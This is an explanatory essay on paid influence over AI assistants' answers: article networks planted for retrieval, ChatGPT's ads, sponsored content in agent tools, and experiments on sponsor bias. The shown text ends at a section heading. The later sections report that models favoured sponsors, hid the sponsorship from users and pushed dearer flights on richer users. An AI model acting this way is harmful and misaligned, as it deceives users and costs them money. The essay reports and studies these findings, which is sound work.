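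The usual format was the listicle, an article that ranks or recommends several products, often under a shopper's question such as "Which brand of liver-support tablets is best?" Listicles grew from 16% of placements on the main Bilibili accounts in 2024 to 57% in 2025, while Chinese assistants were adding web search. Most of the increase came from new accounts, and established ones changed little. The timing suggests that vendors were writing for the assistants, although Tang and colleagues had no access to the vendors' instructions.

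In one of the largest campaigns, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles naming one bicycle brand between June 2024 and September 2026. Many of the articles ranked bicycle makers as "one king and four queens", with the client as king. A shopper who saw the ranking on several sites could reasonably mistake it for common opinion.

### What nine assistants did with the articles

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues put shoppers' questions to nine AI assistants and search tools. A first set of ten questions produced 254 answers, which they used to trace citations. A second set covered 14 clients with long-running campaigns and got 334 answers from eight of the nine. For nearly every question, they compared the client with a control, usually the leading brand in its category.

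They traced the cited pages to the network in three ways. The strictest counted only pages whose author was a network account, which made up 4.5% of the cited pages. Including probable copies on other websites raised the share to 7.2%. Also counting any page that named the client raised it to 20%. That last figure includes genuine news coverage, so it is an upper limit on the network's share, while 4.5% is closer to a minimum.

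| Assistant | Cited pages, strict standard | Cited pages, loosest standard | Answers naming the client | Answers naming the category leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18% | 38% | 46% | 76% |
| Metaso | 5% | 25% | – | – |
| Gemini | 2% | 18% | 64% | 79% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 16% | 43% | 62% |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 0% | 15% | 38% | 67% |
| 360 AI Search | 1% | 15% | 74% | 64% |
| Google AI Mode | 0% | 13% | 57% | 62% |
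| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 13% | 59% | 71% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 5% | 36% | 64% |

Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, had by far the highest share by the strict standard, and it drew heavily on Baidu's own platform, Baijiahao. Articles there benefit from the platform's standing even though no editor has checked them. The ChatGPT figures are weak evidence about the current product because the researchers accessed it through outside services running models from 2024.

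Answers to the second set of questions named the network's clients 52% of the time and the category leaders 68% of the time. The clients' rate is high for lesser-known brands, but the choice of questions favoured them. The researchers picked clients with sustained campaigns and based each question's wording on the titles of that client's own articles. With only 14 questions, the gap between clients and leaders was not statistically significant.

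The number of article placements had no significant relation to how often answers named the client, either among the 14 clients or in a separate test of 40. The category mattered much more. Assistants named the client in at least 79% of answers in five categories, including exam preparation, but in at most 17% in four others, including cat food. Tang and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. Every client had published something, so these comparisons can't rule out that only the first few articles have an effect.

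A citation also doesn't prove that an article changed the answer. In the first set, assistants named the client in 59% of answers that cited a page mentioning it, and in 15% of other answers. The cited page may have put the brand into the answer, but a well-regarded brand would also appear more often in both cited pages and answers without any payment. A paired test, with and without the paid articles in the search results, could separate these explanations. The researchers could also have used their made-up company, which no assistant had any reason to recommend before the articles appeared. But they used it only to find accounts, and none of their questions concerned its products.

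The bicycle campaign comes closest to showing that AI assistants repeat wording from paid articles in their answers. Wenxin repeated the "one king and four queens" ranking in two of three attempts, and 51 of the 98 references behind its answers had the brand or the ranking in their titles. Gemini repeated the claim from a network article on Bilibili. Google AI Overviews named an established competitor as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion, so an assistant can sometimes identify such a claim as promotional.

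The network also promoted GEO vendors. Of 25 answers about which vendors were good, 21 named at least one that the network advertised. Official records helped counter the network's influence. Of 25 answers about whether a particular stock-advice firm was reliable, 19 mentioned that a regulator had penalised it, even though the network had published articles defending it.

### The March 2026 broadcast

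On 15 March 2026, China's state broadcaster used its annual consumer-rights show to test generative engine optimization (GEO) with an invented fitness wristband called the Apollo-9. According to China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026), an industry insider used software that anyone could buy on a shopping site to produce reviews by fictional customers and experts. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) reports that there were more than ten fake articles and that the wristband's specifications were impossible. Within days, two AI models asked to recommend health bracelets listed the Apollo-9 prominently, according to City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI*.

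This is better evidence of cause and effect than the citation counts. Without the articles, the models would have had no Apollo-9 to recommend, so it had practically no chance of appearing. Still, this was one product in a demonstration made for television, and broadcasters don't usually show failed attempts. CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's English-language channel, concluded that paying a vendor could make "almost any product" appear prominently. That conclusion may be too broad, because some cat-food and air-conditioner makers' names hardly ever came up in the GEOHunter test.

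By then GEO was a substantial business. Yicai Global's *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks* cites an estimate by the research firm iiMedia that China's GEO market grew 67% in 2025, to 34.9 billion yuan (about $5.1 billion). That figure presumably includes honest GEO too.

After the broadcast, the network changed its titles but kept publishing. On the main Bilibili accounts, the share of placements with a ranking in the title fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles phrased as a shopper's question became more common. The number of accounts publishing placements each month did not fall.

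The bicycle campaign kept using rankings until the end of August, then dropped most of them within days. Many of the new articles warned readers that rankings or AI answers were misleading, then told them where the brand "really" stood. The switch coincided with a bulletin from China's internet regulator condemning malicious GEO marketing. Tang and colleagues can't say whether the bulletin caused the switch or clients had begun to order something else.

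Software that looked for ranking titles would have missed many of the later articles, much as a search for "PayPerPost" would have missed bloggers who followed IZEA's advice. The coordination was harder to disguise, because accounts still had to promote the same clients and often copied articles from one platform to another within an hour. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend that platforms screen accounts and that assistants treat a group of coordinated pages as one source. Checking whether an answer matches its citations would not help, since an assistant can quote a planted article accurately.

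### Paid material aimed at Western assistants

Nobody has mapped a comparable network in English. Journalists have reported that companies pay for this kind of influence, and others have counted the sources that assistants cite, but little evidence links the payments to the answers. PPC Land's *How brands manipulate ChatGPT to dominate AI search results* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that a growing number of businesses spend substantial sums to influence chatbots' recommendations.

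The clearest covert case comes from Reddit. In June 2026, 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported allegations by moderators of the "biohackers" forum, where people discuss experiments on their own bodies. The moderators said that sellers of peptides and hormone treatments were secretly posting there so that chatbots would pick up the posts. The OECD's *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026) attributes the posts to companies and marketing agencies, but it relies on press coverage without independent confirmation. Moderators see a lot of spam and are well placed to recognise it, but they can't see how often it ends up in a chatbot's answer or what the posters earned.

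Other companies work more openly. Stacker, a start-up, distributes sponsored content for brands such as DoorDash and Unilever to thousands of publishers. In Axios' *GEO drives new brand-media deals* (2026), its chief executive, Noah Greenberg, says that more mentions on other companies' websites increase a brand's visibility in AI answers. Greenberg sells those mentions, so his claim needs checking, but it fits the way retrieval works. Even if every publisher labels the article as sponsored, the assistant may repeat its contents without the label.

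Many of the listicles that Western assistants cite were written by companies that rank themselves first. These are biased, but a reader who follows the link can see whose website it is. Peec AI's *Self-promotional listicles analysis* counted 232,000 citations over 12 weeks, and such articles made up about 4% of ChatGPT's citations and 10 to 11% on other platforms. Listicles on sites that look independent are harder to judge. In *AI trust and the affiliate problem in generative search*, Morabito (2026), a marketer who is probably in a position to know, says that companies often pay for their places in them, but he gives no count.

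The tactic may be growing less effective. Seer Interactive's *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search* found that ChatGPT's citations of listicles fell by 30% between December 2025 and January 2026. Peec AI, which studied only self-promotional listicles and covered a different period, saw no sustained decline. Both companies sell services to marketers who want to appear in AI answers.

In *How Self-Promotional Listicles in AI Search May Backfire and Benefit Competitors*, Ray examined 100 listicles aimed at business customers and concluded that Google may cite a company's list while recommending the competitors on it. This is another reason not to treat the GEOHunter citation shares as a measure of influence.

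### Google's rules in 2026

Google's spam policies did not mention AI answers until May 2026, although PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* recounts that marketers had been pointing out self-promotional listicles in those answers for a year. Google then added a reference to generative AI to the policies' definition of spam. It told Search Engine Roundtable that it wanted to make clear that the policies covered all of Google Search (*Google*, 2026). Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* described the change as clarifying existing rules, and a site that breaks them can lose its place in the results.

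Google's current policies still treat a paid article as spam if its links pass on ranking credit. A separate rule covers outside articles that a website publishes mainly so that they benefit from the site's good ranking, such as sponsored reviews of payday loans on an educational site. That rule exempts forums designed for users' own posts, so it would not cover the peptide sellers on Reddit, although the general ban on manipulating AI answers might. In the European Economic Area, Google doesn't apply its usual penalty for breaking the rule on outside articles, and instead ranks the section containing them separately from the rest of the site.

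Google's remedy for paid links has changed little since 2007. The publisher adds a no-follow or "sponsored" tag, and the link stops counting toward search rankings. But the tag applies only to the link, and an AI assistant also uses the text around it. If a magazine published a paid article calling a mattress the best of the year and tagged every link as Google requires, an assistant could still repeat the claim to someone shopping for a bed.

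## Ads beside AI answers and inside agents' tools

Planting articles is an indirect way to reach people who use AI assistants. Since February 2026, OpenAI has also sold labeled ads that appear below ChatGPT's answers. Businesses that run tools for AI agents also earn money from the products they list, usually with much less disclosure.

### ChatGPT's ads

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience at Harvard in May 2024 that he hated ads, according to *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026). He called combining ads with AI "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would introduce ads.

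The test began on 9 February with logged-in adults in the United States who used the Free tier or Go, the cheapest subscription. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that free users could opt out in exchange for fewer messages a day. OpenAI at first required advertisers to spend at least $200,000, which limited the test to large companies. It later cut the minimum to $50,000, but some advertisers struggled to spend their budgets because ChatGPT showed too few ads. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT ads have begun showing up for logged out users* reports that OpenAI made more space for ads partly by showing them to people who hadn't logged in.

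ChatGPT's ads then expanded quickly. In March OpenAI announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in May it opened a self-service website where small businesses could buy ads. By 11 August it had added Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. A week later OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced an expansion to 31 more countries, and on 21 October OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* brought the total to 89. More than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns by then, compared with the roughly 6,500 that had signed up with PayPerPost in its first year.

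*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites reports that the pilot was earning at a rate of about $100 million a year within six weeks. By the end of August the rate was $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

A standard ChatGPT ad is a small card with the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a line or two of text and a picture. In October OpenAI added a visual format that appears while ChatGPT is generating an image (*Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). Later that month it widened the standard card and let all advertisers use several pictures (Schwartz, *OpenAI's ChatGPT Gets Wider Ads, Multi-Image Ads Expands, Expansion & More*, 2026).

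### How OpenAI chooses an ad

Advertisers write "context hints" that describe the conversations where their product might be relevant, and OpenAI's software looks for matches. They can't buy a particular question. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes two steps. The software first turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its meaning) and uses them to find ads on similar subjects. A language model trained for the purpose then interprets the chat and selects candidate ads.

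An auction decides which ad appears in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, an introduction for advertisers, calls it a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" but doesn't give the formula. In the usual version, each ad's score is its bid multiplied by its estimated relevance. The ad with the highest score wins, and the advertiser pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone asks for a quick dinner recipe. A meal-kit company bids $3 a click and its ad has a relevance of 0.8, while a bank bids $5 and its ad has a relevance of 0.4. The meal-kit company wins by 2.4 to 2.0 and pays $2.50 (2.0 / 0.8) if the user clicks.

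OpenAI recommends that advertisers paying per click start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5, roughly the price of a whole post from one of PayPerPost's cheaper bloggers in 2007.

OpenAI's central promise is that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." The system's design gives this some support. EconoTimes reports that the ad system runs separately from the one that writes the reply, so a delay or failure in the ad system doesn't hold up the answer. The ad system needs information about the conversation, but ChatGPT can write its answer without receiving anything from the ad system.

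But even with separate systems, the model itself could be trained to favor advertisers. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* objects that users can't check for this because they have no access to the training data or the fine-tuning process. That's true, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI has broken its promise. Doing so would also be a great risk for the company, since many of its employees would presumably have to know.

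OpenAI has changed its other rules more freely. In February it said that ads could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, reported in August that the rules had changed four times since March. OpenAI now tells users that some health and finance companies may advertise, though not near conversations about "personal health", and that it doesn't currently accept political ads. "Personal health" is narrower than "health" and may not cover, for example, a conversation comparing the prices of vitamin brands.

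In September OpenAI also began testing Sponsored Agents, which it announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an agent that the advertiser sponsors. As with the Acme shop assistant in the Model Spec, the user has some reason to expect a sales pitch. But the conversation starts inside ChatGPT, where the user had just been getting supposedly neutral advice. A person who asks both ChatGPT and the agent which running shoes suit a bad knee may lose track of which one a shoe company sponsors. OpenAI has also said it will explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users. In advertising, "native" usually describes an ad that looks like the material around it.

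### What other companies chose

In May 2025, Google put ads in the desktop version of AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. By December it had extended them to eleven more countries, according to *Just Ask for a Table*. It also sells ads in AI Mode, its chatbot-style search. According to Schneier on Security, Microsoft's Copilot and Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus also have ads.

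Google has been more careful with the Gemini app. Goldman (2026) noted in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* that Google said it had no current plans for ads there two days before OpenAI's announcement in January. In late March, Search Engine Land reported that Gemini still had no sponsored items but that Google wasn't ruling them out. Google can wait to put ads in Gemini because it already shows them in two other AI products next to its search engine.

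Perplexity, an AI search company, began testing ads in 2024 and later withdrew them. Its executives told reporters in February 2026 that ads could lead users to doubt everything in an answer. This is Pete Blackshaw's 2006 argument about over-grazing, applied to a single company. Perplexity would bear the loss of trust itself, whereas most of the loss caused by a paid blogger could fall on other bloggers.

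Anthropic refused ads from the start. In *Claude is a space to think*, a post from the same month, it said that its assistant Claude would have no ads and that advertisers would not influence its answers. It noted that people tell an assistant private things, and it worried about how ad revenue would affect its own incentives. If a user mentions trouble sleeping, for example, a company that depends on ads has a reason to make its assistant turn the conversation towards something to buy. The concern is reasonable, but Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and business customers, so refusing ads costs it less than it would cost OpenAI. Anthropic also used its refusal as a selling point. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* reports that both companies advertised during the Super Bowl and that Anthropic's commercials were better received.

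### What outsiders have measured

In August 2026, Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaé Metaxa published *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, the first detailed audit of ChatGPT's ads. They used a sock puppet audit, in which researchers create accounts that imitate different kinds of user and record what each account is shown. Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that they modelled 91 accounts on neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-up.

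The accounts held more than 127,000 conversations using a set of 335 prompts, an average of about four conversations per prompt for each account. ChatGPT showed them 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, or roughly one ad for every 35 conversations. Retailers and companies in the information sector placed about 57% of the ads. Most ads promoted the advertiser in general rather than a particular product.

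Accounts modelled on poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to get ads. The odds ratio was 0.98 for each additional $1,000 of median household income, so the odds of seeing an ad fell by about 2% with every $1,000. Between two neighbourhoods $50,000 apart, the odds in the richer one were about 0.36 times those in the poorer one (0.98 to the power of 50), though the published ratio is rounded, so the true figure could be noticeably higher or lower. Lurie and her colleagues couldn't tell why. Advertisers may have chosen their audiences, or the simulated users' conversations may have differed in ways that attracted ads. They found no significant relation between race and ads, but their sample was too small to settle the question.

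The most useful finding for the comparison with paid blogging is that the ads stood clearly apart from the text of the answer. This confirms that OpenAI kept its promise to separate ads from answers. It is little evidence that OpenAI kept its promise not to let ads influence the answers, because researchers who collect labelled ads will not find an unlabelled paid recommendation in the answer above them.

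SE Ranking, which sells software for tracking search results and AI answers, has published a larger count. On 23 July 2026 it put 50,006 commercial prompts to ChatGPT in the United States and got ads on 25.94% of them, each a single card below the answer. Deda compares this with 29.45% for Google's AI Mode on the same prompts, where most ads came in pairs. The ChatGPT rate is far higher than in the academic audit, probably because SE Ranking used only commercial prompts, which attract advertisers. The count covers a single day, and SE Ranking sells a tool for monitoring these ads.

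SE Ranking also checked whether advertisers appeared in the answers above their ads. The answer mentioned the advertiser's brand in 4.44% of cases and cited its website in 3.63%. One would expect higher rates if buying an ad also led to a recommendation, so the result is evidence against the crudest kind of favouritism. It doesn't rule out a small effect. Measuring one would require knowing how often the same companies appeared in ChatGPT's answers before they advertised.

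The low overlap is partly due to poor matching. About one ad in seven was no more relevant to the question than an ad picked at random. Someone who asked about a subscription to the *Star-Ledger*, a New Jersey newspaper, got an ad for a Texas electricity supplier. No sensible answer would have mentioned that supplier, whether it paid or not.

ChatGPT showed ads on 28.69% of the healthcare prompts, compared with 2.64% in AI Mode. The ChatGPT rate may be consistent with OpenAI's February rule, despite appearances. SE Ranking chose commercial prompts, and a person shopping for a health product is not necessarily describing an illness. The "News & Politics" category had a similar rate, and many of its prompts were about newspaper subscriptions.

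### The precedent of search advertising

A labelled card below an answer is more like a search ad than a PayPerPost post. The advertiser writes the ad, an auction sets the price, and the platform labels it and puts it in a fixed place. PayPerPost's advertisers instead paid for posts in the blogger's own voice. OpenAI sells the space below ChatGPT's answer, and as long as it keeps its promise, advertisers can't pay to change the answer itself.

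It is also easier to tell who is responsible for disclosure. PayPerPost left thousands of bloggers to decide how to tell readers about the money, whereas OpenAI controls the label on every ChatGPT ad. If the label is too faint, a critic or regulator knows whom to blame. OpenAI can make the label clearer or fainter everywhere with one change.

Search engines took some time to separate paid results from the rest. GoTo.com, which opened in 1998, ranked websites by how much they bid for each click and displayed the bids. Other search engines put its listings above their own results, sometimes under headings such as "featured" that didn't make the payment clear. Several also sold paid inclusion, in which a website paid to have its pages added to the index or revisited more often. Those pages then appeared unmarked among the ordinary results.

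The Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* cites an early paper in which Google's founders, Brin and Page, predicted that search engines funded by ads would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". Google now gets most of its revenue from ads.

In 2001 Commercial Alert, a consumer group linked to Ralph Nader, complained about these practices to the Federal Trade Commission. The commission's staff took no formal action, but on 27 June 2002 they wrote to search engine companies. They told the companies to distinguish results with paid rankings from unpaid ones, explain their use of paid inclusion clearly, and avoid misleading people about how they chose results. The staff didn't ask for a label on each paid-inclusion page, so a general explanation could be enough, though it would be close to a blanket disclosure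 and have the same weakness.

Labels on paid results became standard practice, but they later became harder to notice, so the commission's staff wrote to search engines again in 2013.

If search is the better precedent for ChatGPT, the most likely problem is that users will gradually stop noticing the ad labels. Hidden endorsements remain a concern because search engines that labelled the ads at the top of the page also took money for some of the ordinary results further down, a practice known as paid inclusion. Labelled ads are therefore weak evidence that the rest of the page is free of payment.

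### Ads in the tools that agents use

Outside the big assistants, AI advertising looks less like search advertising. An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, such as comparing hotels and then booking one, and relies heavily on tools. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The operator of an MCP server publishes descriptions of the server's tools and can put ads in the results they return to the model. For example, a shopping server might return a list of kettles with a paid listing at the top, marked "[Sponsored]".

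In November 2026, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues measured how common this is (*Ads for Agents*, 2026). They gathered 332,130 server addresses from directories, software packages, security certificate records and configuration files on GitHub. Of these, 101,363 responded without a login and listed what they offered. The researchers then called hundreds of thousands of tools that only retrieve information, using queries a language model wrote for each tool. They used software to flag signs of advertising in the replies and descriptions, and language models with a shared set of definitions to judge a large sample of the servers. They did not open any of the ad links, because a click might have cost an advertiser money.

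They found evidence of ads on 579 servers, or 0.57% of those that responded. Of these, 495 mentioned sponsored or affiliate content in their descriptions, 226 returned ads during the test, and 142 did both. After correcting for the servers they had not sampled, the researchers estimate that about 500 would have returned ads. In a separate check of 122,656 packages that people install on their own computers, 52 contained ads.

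Advertising in tools is therefore rare so far, though the count is a minimum. Almost 160,000 of the addresses required a login, and the researchers couldn't see what those servers return. Each server also counts once, no matter how many people use it, so the share of users who encounter such ads could be much higher or lower than 0.57%.

The researchers also identified 173 companies that sell advertising for chatbots and agents, far more than current demand seems to justify. Only 10 servers mentioned any of these companies in their descriptions. The people who run the servers placed 54% of the 5,163 distinct ads in the sample themselves and were the main source on about half of the 226 servers. Other services or third parties supplied 4%. The researchers couldn't identify the source of the remaining 42%, partly because an operator's own ads leave the clearest traces, so the operators' true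 share could be anywhere from 54% to 96%.

Most of the operators' ads were affiliate links. One server, wem3.ai, wraps links from the affiliate company Awin in its own web addresses. Such a server may be collecting a commission on the same products it would have returned anyway, so the commission isn't evidence that the recommendation changed. Colleen Caldwell, by contrast, wrote her film post for the $12. Still, a server operator who earns 8% from one shop and nothing from another has an obvious reason to list the first. The researchers found only 197 ads, on 9 servers, where the operator had added a sponsored item to the results.

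### What the tools disclose

Pouryousef and colleagues checked 6,499 ads for five kinds of information that European law and American guidance call for.

| Information given with the ad | Share of ads |
|---|---|
| Name of the advertiser | 30.0% |
| Statement of the commercial relationship | 28.7% |
| Explicit label such as "sponsored" | 9.3% |
| Separation from unpaid results | 6.5% |
| Reason for showing the ad | 5.5% |
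| None of these | 42.2% |

The first row probably makes the operators look better than they are. A link to a shop often names the shop whether or not anybody earns a commission, so the name alone doesn't reveal a payment.

Ads had an average of 3 of the 5 elements when the server put the information in separate data fields, compared with 1.17 for ads with a marker in the text. Some of that gap is automatic, because a separate field for ads already labels them and sets them apart.

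Almost two thirds of the links (64.9%) hid their destination, most often behind a redirect on the operator's own website, such as operator.com/go/abc123. Operators can use redirects just to count clicks, but an agent still can't see where the link goes without opening it. The blogger Lynn Terry disguised her affiliate links in a similar way. Ordinary ad-blocking software doesn't help much, since EasyList, a widely used list of advertising addresses, matched only 4.5% of the links.

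The researchers tested whether servers chose ads to suit the question by sending 171 tools the same queries several times and then varying them. They compared replies using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of ads two replies share divided by the number of distinct ads across both. Two replies with five ads each and three in common score 3/7, or 0.43. Repeated queries scored 0.94 on average. The score fell by 0.42 when the topic changed and by 0.40 when only the purpose changed, for instance from "[topic]" to "buy [topic] online".

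Servers do adapt their ads to the query, as the researchers conclude, but this may be less calculated than it sounds. If most of the ads are affiliate links attached to ordinary results, any working search tool will return different links for a different question. By contrast, the amount of disclosure within each tool was the same whether or not the user seemed ready to buy, which is more telling.

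### Why this is closer to paid blogging

This resembles PayPerPost in the number of people making decisions. Hundreds of server operators each choose whether to take money and whether to disclose it, and most are too small for anyone to write about. A few disclose well, others disclose in part, and many say nothing, much as Mike Friedman predicted for a large enough network of bloggers. A rule that applied only to advertising networks would reach few of these servers.

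In one respect the tools are harder to regulate than the blogs were. PayPerPost approved and paid for each post, so it could make disclosure a condition of payment once it decided to. No single marketplace approves and pays for the ads in tools. The nearest equivalents are the affiliate programmes that pay the commissions, such as Amazon's and Awin's, and Dan Rua was already complaining in 2008 that the biggest affiliate networks didn't mention disclosure in their terms.

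Pouryousef and colleagues propose disclosing ads through MCP itself, because all the servers share it. Each ad in a tool's reply would come with standard fields for the label, the advertiser, the reason for showing it and the link's destination. The app could display these fields next to the item, whatever the model wrote. Operators would fill in the fields, so a dishonest one could leave them blank. The app or a directory could catch some undisclosed ads by looking for affiliate codes in links that the operator had declared unpaid.

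Outsiders can inspect the tools, but not ChatGPT's training. The researchers sent the servers questions and read the replies, as Jon Fine had searched for sponsored posts in 2006. The person using the agent sees less, because the reply goes to the model first. A blogger's readers saw whatever disclosure the blogger had written, but a model can drop the word "sponsored" when it turns a list of kettles into a paragraph of advice. In experiments, models instructed to favour a sponsor have concealed the sponsorship from users. Nobody has yet measured how often the few labels that tools do provide appear in agents' answers.

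## Models that favour a sponsor in the answer itself

An agent's tools can offer a paid product, but the model may not recommend it. The company that runs the assistant can influence the recommendation more directly. The lightest intervention is to put an ad in the text the model reads before it answers. The company could also add an instruction to the system prompt, have a second program rewrite the finished answer, let advertisers bid for influence over the wording, or train the model to favour the sponsor.

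Most of the evidence concerns ads and system prompts, which researchers can test without access to a model's weights. The researchers wrote the prompts and placed the ads themselves, so their results show how models would behave if a company did the same, not what any company actually does.

### An ad placed before the question

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested how drug ads affect AI models' answers, in a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* on 11 November 2026. Physicians wrote 33 clinical cases, and 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic answered them with and without a real, clearly labelled drug ad just before the case. Everything else stayed the same. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that the models chose the advertised drug in 47.6% of responses with the ad and 35% without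 it. Because the test was paired, the difference of almost 13 percentage points directly estimates the kind of influence that Qiu and Mei define.

In *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude : une publicité suffit à orienter leurs recommandations de médicaments*, Jeannot (2026) reports large differences between companies in how ads affected their models' choices among four drugs. The ad described its product without asking for a recommendation. The ads shifted the choices of all three Gemini models by more than 20 points and those of OpenAI's models by 3 to 18, but had no clear effect on the three most advanced Claude models. In four combinations of model and case, the advertised drug went from never being chosen to being chosen every time. Two of these involved dapagliflozin for heart failure.

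The ads mostly changed which of several reasonable treatments the model preferred. They did not clearly increase recommendations of unproven supplements or unsuitable drugs, so a doctor who checked a single answer would probably find nothing wrong with it. The patient might still get a more expensive drug, but Omar and colleagues did not study costs or prescriptions.

When the models explained their choices in their own words, only 29.9% of the responses mentioned the ad, ranging from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. Responses that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the ad's claims, while other responses repeated 19.4%. Part of that gap would exist without the ad, because an answer that recommends a drug naturally lists its benefits.

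OpenAI says ChatGPT's ads don't reach the model that writes the answer, so this effect should not occur there. It could occur in an assistant that retrieves a web page containing a drug ad. But an ad halfway down a long page might have less effect than the ad in the test, which came right before the question in a conversation with nothing else in it.

### How agents react to a "sponsored" tag

Shopping agents often see labelled ads, and the label can make them less likely to choose the product. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) estimates how tags, position and price affect an agent's choice among listed products. In one set of results from August 2025, the "sponsored" tag has a coefficient of −0.263. The tag therefore multiplied the odds of a purchase by about 0.77 (e^−0.263), roughly the effect of a 13% higher price.

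A place in the top row multiplied the odds by 1.41, so a sponsor that bought such a place and had its product labelled as an ad would still have come out slightly ahead. An "Overall Pick" tag multiplied the odds by 6.7, so a shop that secretly sold that tag would be offering something much more valuable than a labelled ad.

*CAVEAT* (2026) describes a test in a simulated shop where sponsored products occupy labelled slots near the top of the search results. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the best purchase 100% of the time without these placements and 63.3% of the time with them. When the researchers moved an inferior product into a sponsored slot, the agent bought it in 48 of 60 attempts, having never bought it before.

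The two results are compatible, because a sponsored slot in *CAVEAT* combines a label with a high position, and the position may account for most of the slot's effect. But the results suggest that the standard labels Pouryousef and colleagues propose for agents' tools would not be enough on their own, since an agent can read the word "sponsored" and still buy the worse product.

### A suggestion in the system prompt

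An operator can use the system prompt to ask a model directly for favouritism. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested this on 23 models by having each act as the assistant on a flight-booking site. In the system prompt, they suggested that the model prioritise a few sponsoring airlines, which they chose at random for each trial. Because this was a suggestion, a model could recommend another airline without disobeying.

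The user then asked for help choosing between two flights. According to *Just Ask for a Table*, which later replicated the experiments, the sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other cost $500 to $700 on a comparable schedule. Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and apparent wealth of the user.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Two rewordings of the system prompt made no significant difference, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one particular phrase. The table shows five of the newest models. Its last column comes from a second experiment, in which the user had already asked to book with an airline that wasn't a sponsor.

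| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Left the sponsorship unmentioned when raising a sponsored flight |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 95–100% |

The newest of these models came out in late 2025, and their successors may behave differently. Making models larger is unlikely to solve the problem by itself. Larger models favoured the sponsor less than smaller ones in the Claude and Gemini families, but more in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families.

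### Richer users and dearer flights

Wu and colleagues signalled the user's wealth through details such as occupation. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of users who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus. The paper's figures for Gemini 3 Pro are inconsistent, but all of them show a large gap. When models reasoned before answering, they recommended the sponsored flight to well-off users about 17 points more often, with no reliable change for poorer users.

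A rich traveller who follows the recommendation gets nothing for the extra $700. A model might reason that the traveller will hardly notice the money, but that is more a reason to expect no complaint than a reason to make the recommendation.

In a further test, Wu and colleagues stated the user's wealth and the site's commission outright, then fitted this formula to each model's choices:

P(sponsored) = σ(α + β × (c₀ − c₁)/w + γ × r × c₁)

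Here c₁ is the price of the sponsored flight, c₀ the price of the other flight, w the user's wealth and r the commission rate. The function σ turns any number into a probability. α is the model's baseline leaning towards the sponsor, β its sensitivity to the user's cost and γ its sensitivity to the company's commission. With prices of $1,300 and $600, the β term is −0.7β for a user with $1,000 but only −0.0035β for one with $200,000.

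Most models responded to the cost to the user, but far fewer responded consistently to the commission. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern in the replication. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed how often it recommended the sponsored option by a few percentage points at most, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased sponsored recommendations by 78 to 80 percentage points. It still recommended the sponsored option in 10 to 15% of trials to users with $500, who could not afford the ticket.

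On PayPerPost, the best-paid offers filled up first because the bloggers received the fee. A model receives no fee, and its answers seem to depend more on whether it is asked to favour a sponsor than on how much the sponsor pays. An operator could therefore sell a strong recommendation at a low price.

### What the models left out

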